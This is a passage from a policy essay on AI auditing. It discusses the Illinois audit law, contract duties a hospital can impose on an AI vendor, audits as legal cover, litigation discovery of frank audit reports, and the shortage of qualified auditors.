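Illinois comes closest to supplying all five. A developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, and the next year's auditor can check whether it has stopped. But the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. If an auditor recommended a stronger test for biological weapons, the developer could publish the recommendation, ignore it, and receive the same one a year later without breaking Section 10, as long as it still followed its own weaker framework.

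The hospital can put all five duties in its contract with the vendor without waiting for better laws. The vendor would have to answer any serious finding within two working days and supply a fix within 30. A tester chosen by the hospital would check the fix on new cases. The promises in the earlier sample claim would cover the other two duties: telling other customers would meet the publication duty, and refunding the fee would be the penalty.

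### Audits as legal cover

Some companies may want an audit mainly for protection in court, which an early draft of SB 813 offered. If a certified AI product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. But the developers most likely to be sued would have benefited most from the presumption, and they would have had the most to gain from a lenient certifier. TRUSTe's privacy seals similarly attracted less trustworthy websites. The enacted law's digest doesn't mention the presumption.

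An audit can give a developer some legal protection even if no rule specifically grants it. The Illinois law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which a favourable audit report would help to show. According to LegiScan, the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it, though they may still be able to sue under other laws.

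This objection gives readers good reason to check an audit's scope carefully, but it is a weak argument against having audits. A court can recognise that an audit of whether a developer followed its plan doesn't show that the plan was adequate. If an audit finds a serious fault and the developer ignores the written warning, the developer will also find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

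### Frank reports as evidence in lawsuits

Companies worry that an honest audit report could be used against them in court as a dated record of what they knew. Developers may therefore ask auditors to report the worst findings by phone instead of in writing, or to describe a dangerous fault in mild terms. Either would make the report less useful to the engineers who have to fix the fault.

Illinois has dealt with part of this problem. It will exempt unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes held by the state from its public-records law, so a journalist or a competitor can't request them. But such an exemption doesn't normally prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own unredacted copy, which the Act requires the developer to keep for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

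American aviation law offers a compromise. People who sue for damages after a crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A law on AI audits could similarly keep an auditor's opinions and recommendations out of court while allowing the test results. The protection could end if the developer missed its deadline for responding, which would give the developer another reason to act. Audits would still be somewhat less frank, but patients harmed by a fault that a company knew about should be able to prove that it knew.

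### Too few auditors for the mandates

Outside evaluators already lack money, staff and information, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Compulsory audits could stretch them further. A requirement to use scarce assessors can cause long delays, as it did for medical device makers in Europe.

How serious the shortage is depends on what the audits involve. If eight developers each need a team of ten for three months, the audits would take 20 person-years, which seems manageable for a field that Brundage and colleagues think has a few hundred full-time specialists. If each developer needed 25 people all year, the audits would take 200 person-years and occupy a large share of those specialists. The Illinois audits are probably closer to the smaller figure. Much of the work is reading records, interviewing staff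 and comparing what they did with the framework, and accountants and security specialists can do a lot of that.

Audits are more likely to be shallow than late. A company that hadn't chosen its auditor when the White House published its deadlines had four weeks to find one, which favours whichever firms are available. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and requiring audits. That is enough time to train people to check records, but probably not to train many who can test a frontier model.

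Waiting for more auditors before requiring audits can prolong the shortage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, and auditing firms have little reason to train staff for work that depends on an invitation. A mandate gives them paying clients. Starting with the largest developers, as Illinois has done, keeps early demand small. Regulators could also save specialists' time by having them retest serious findings before starting another full audit of a developer that hasn't acted on the last one.
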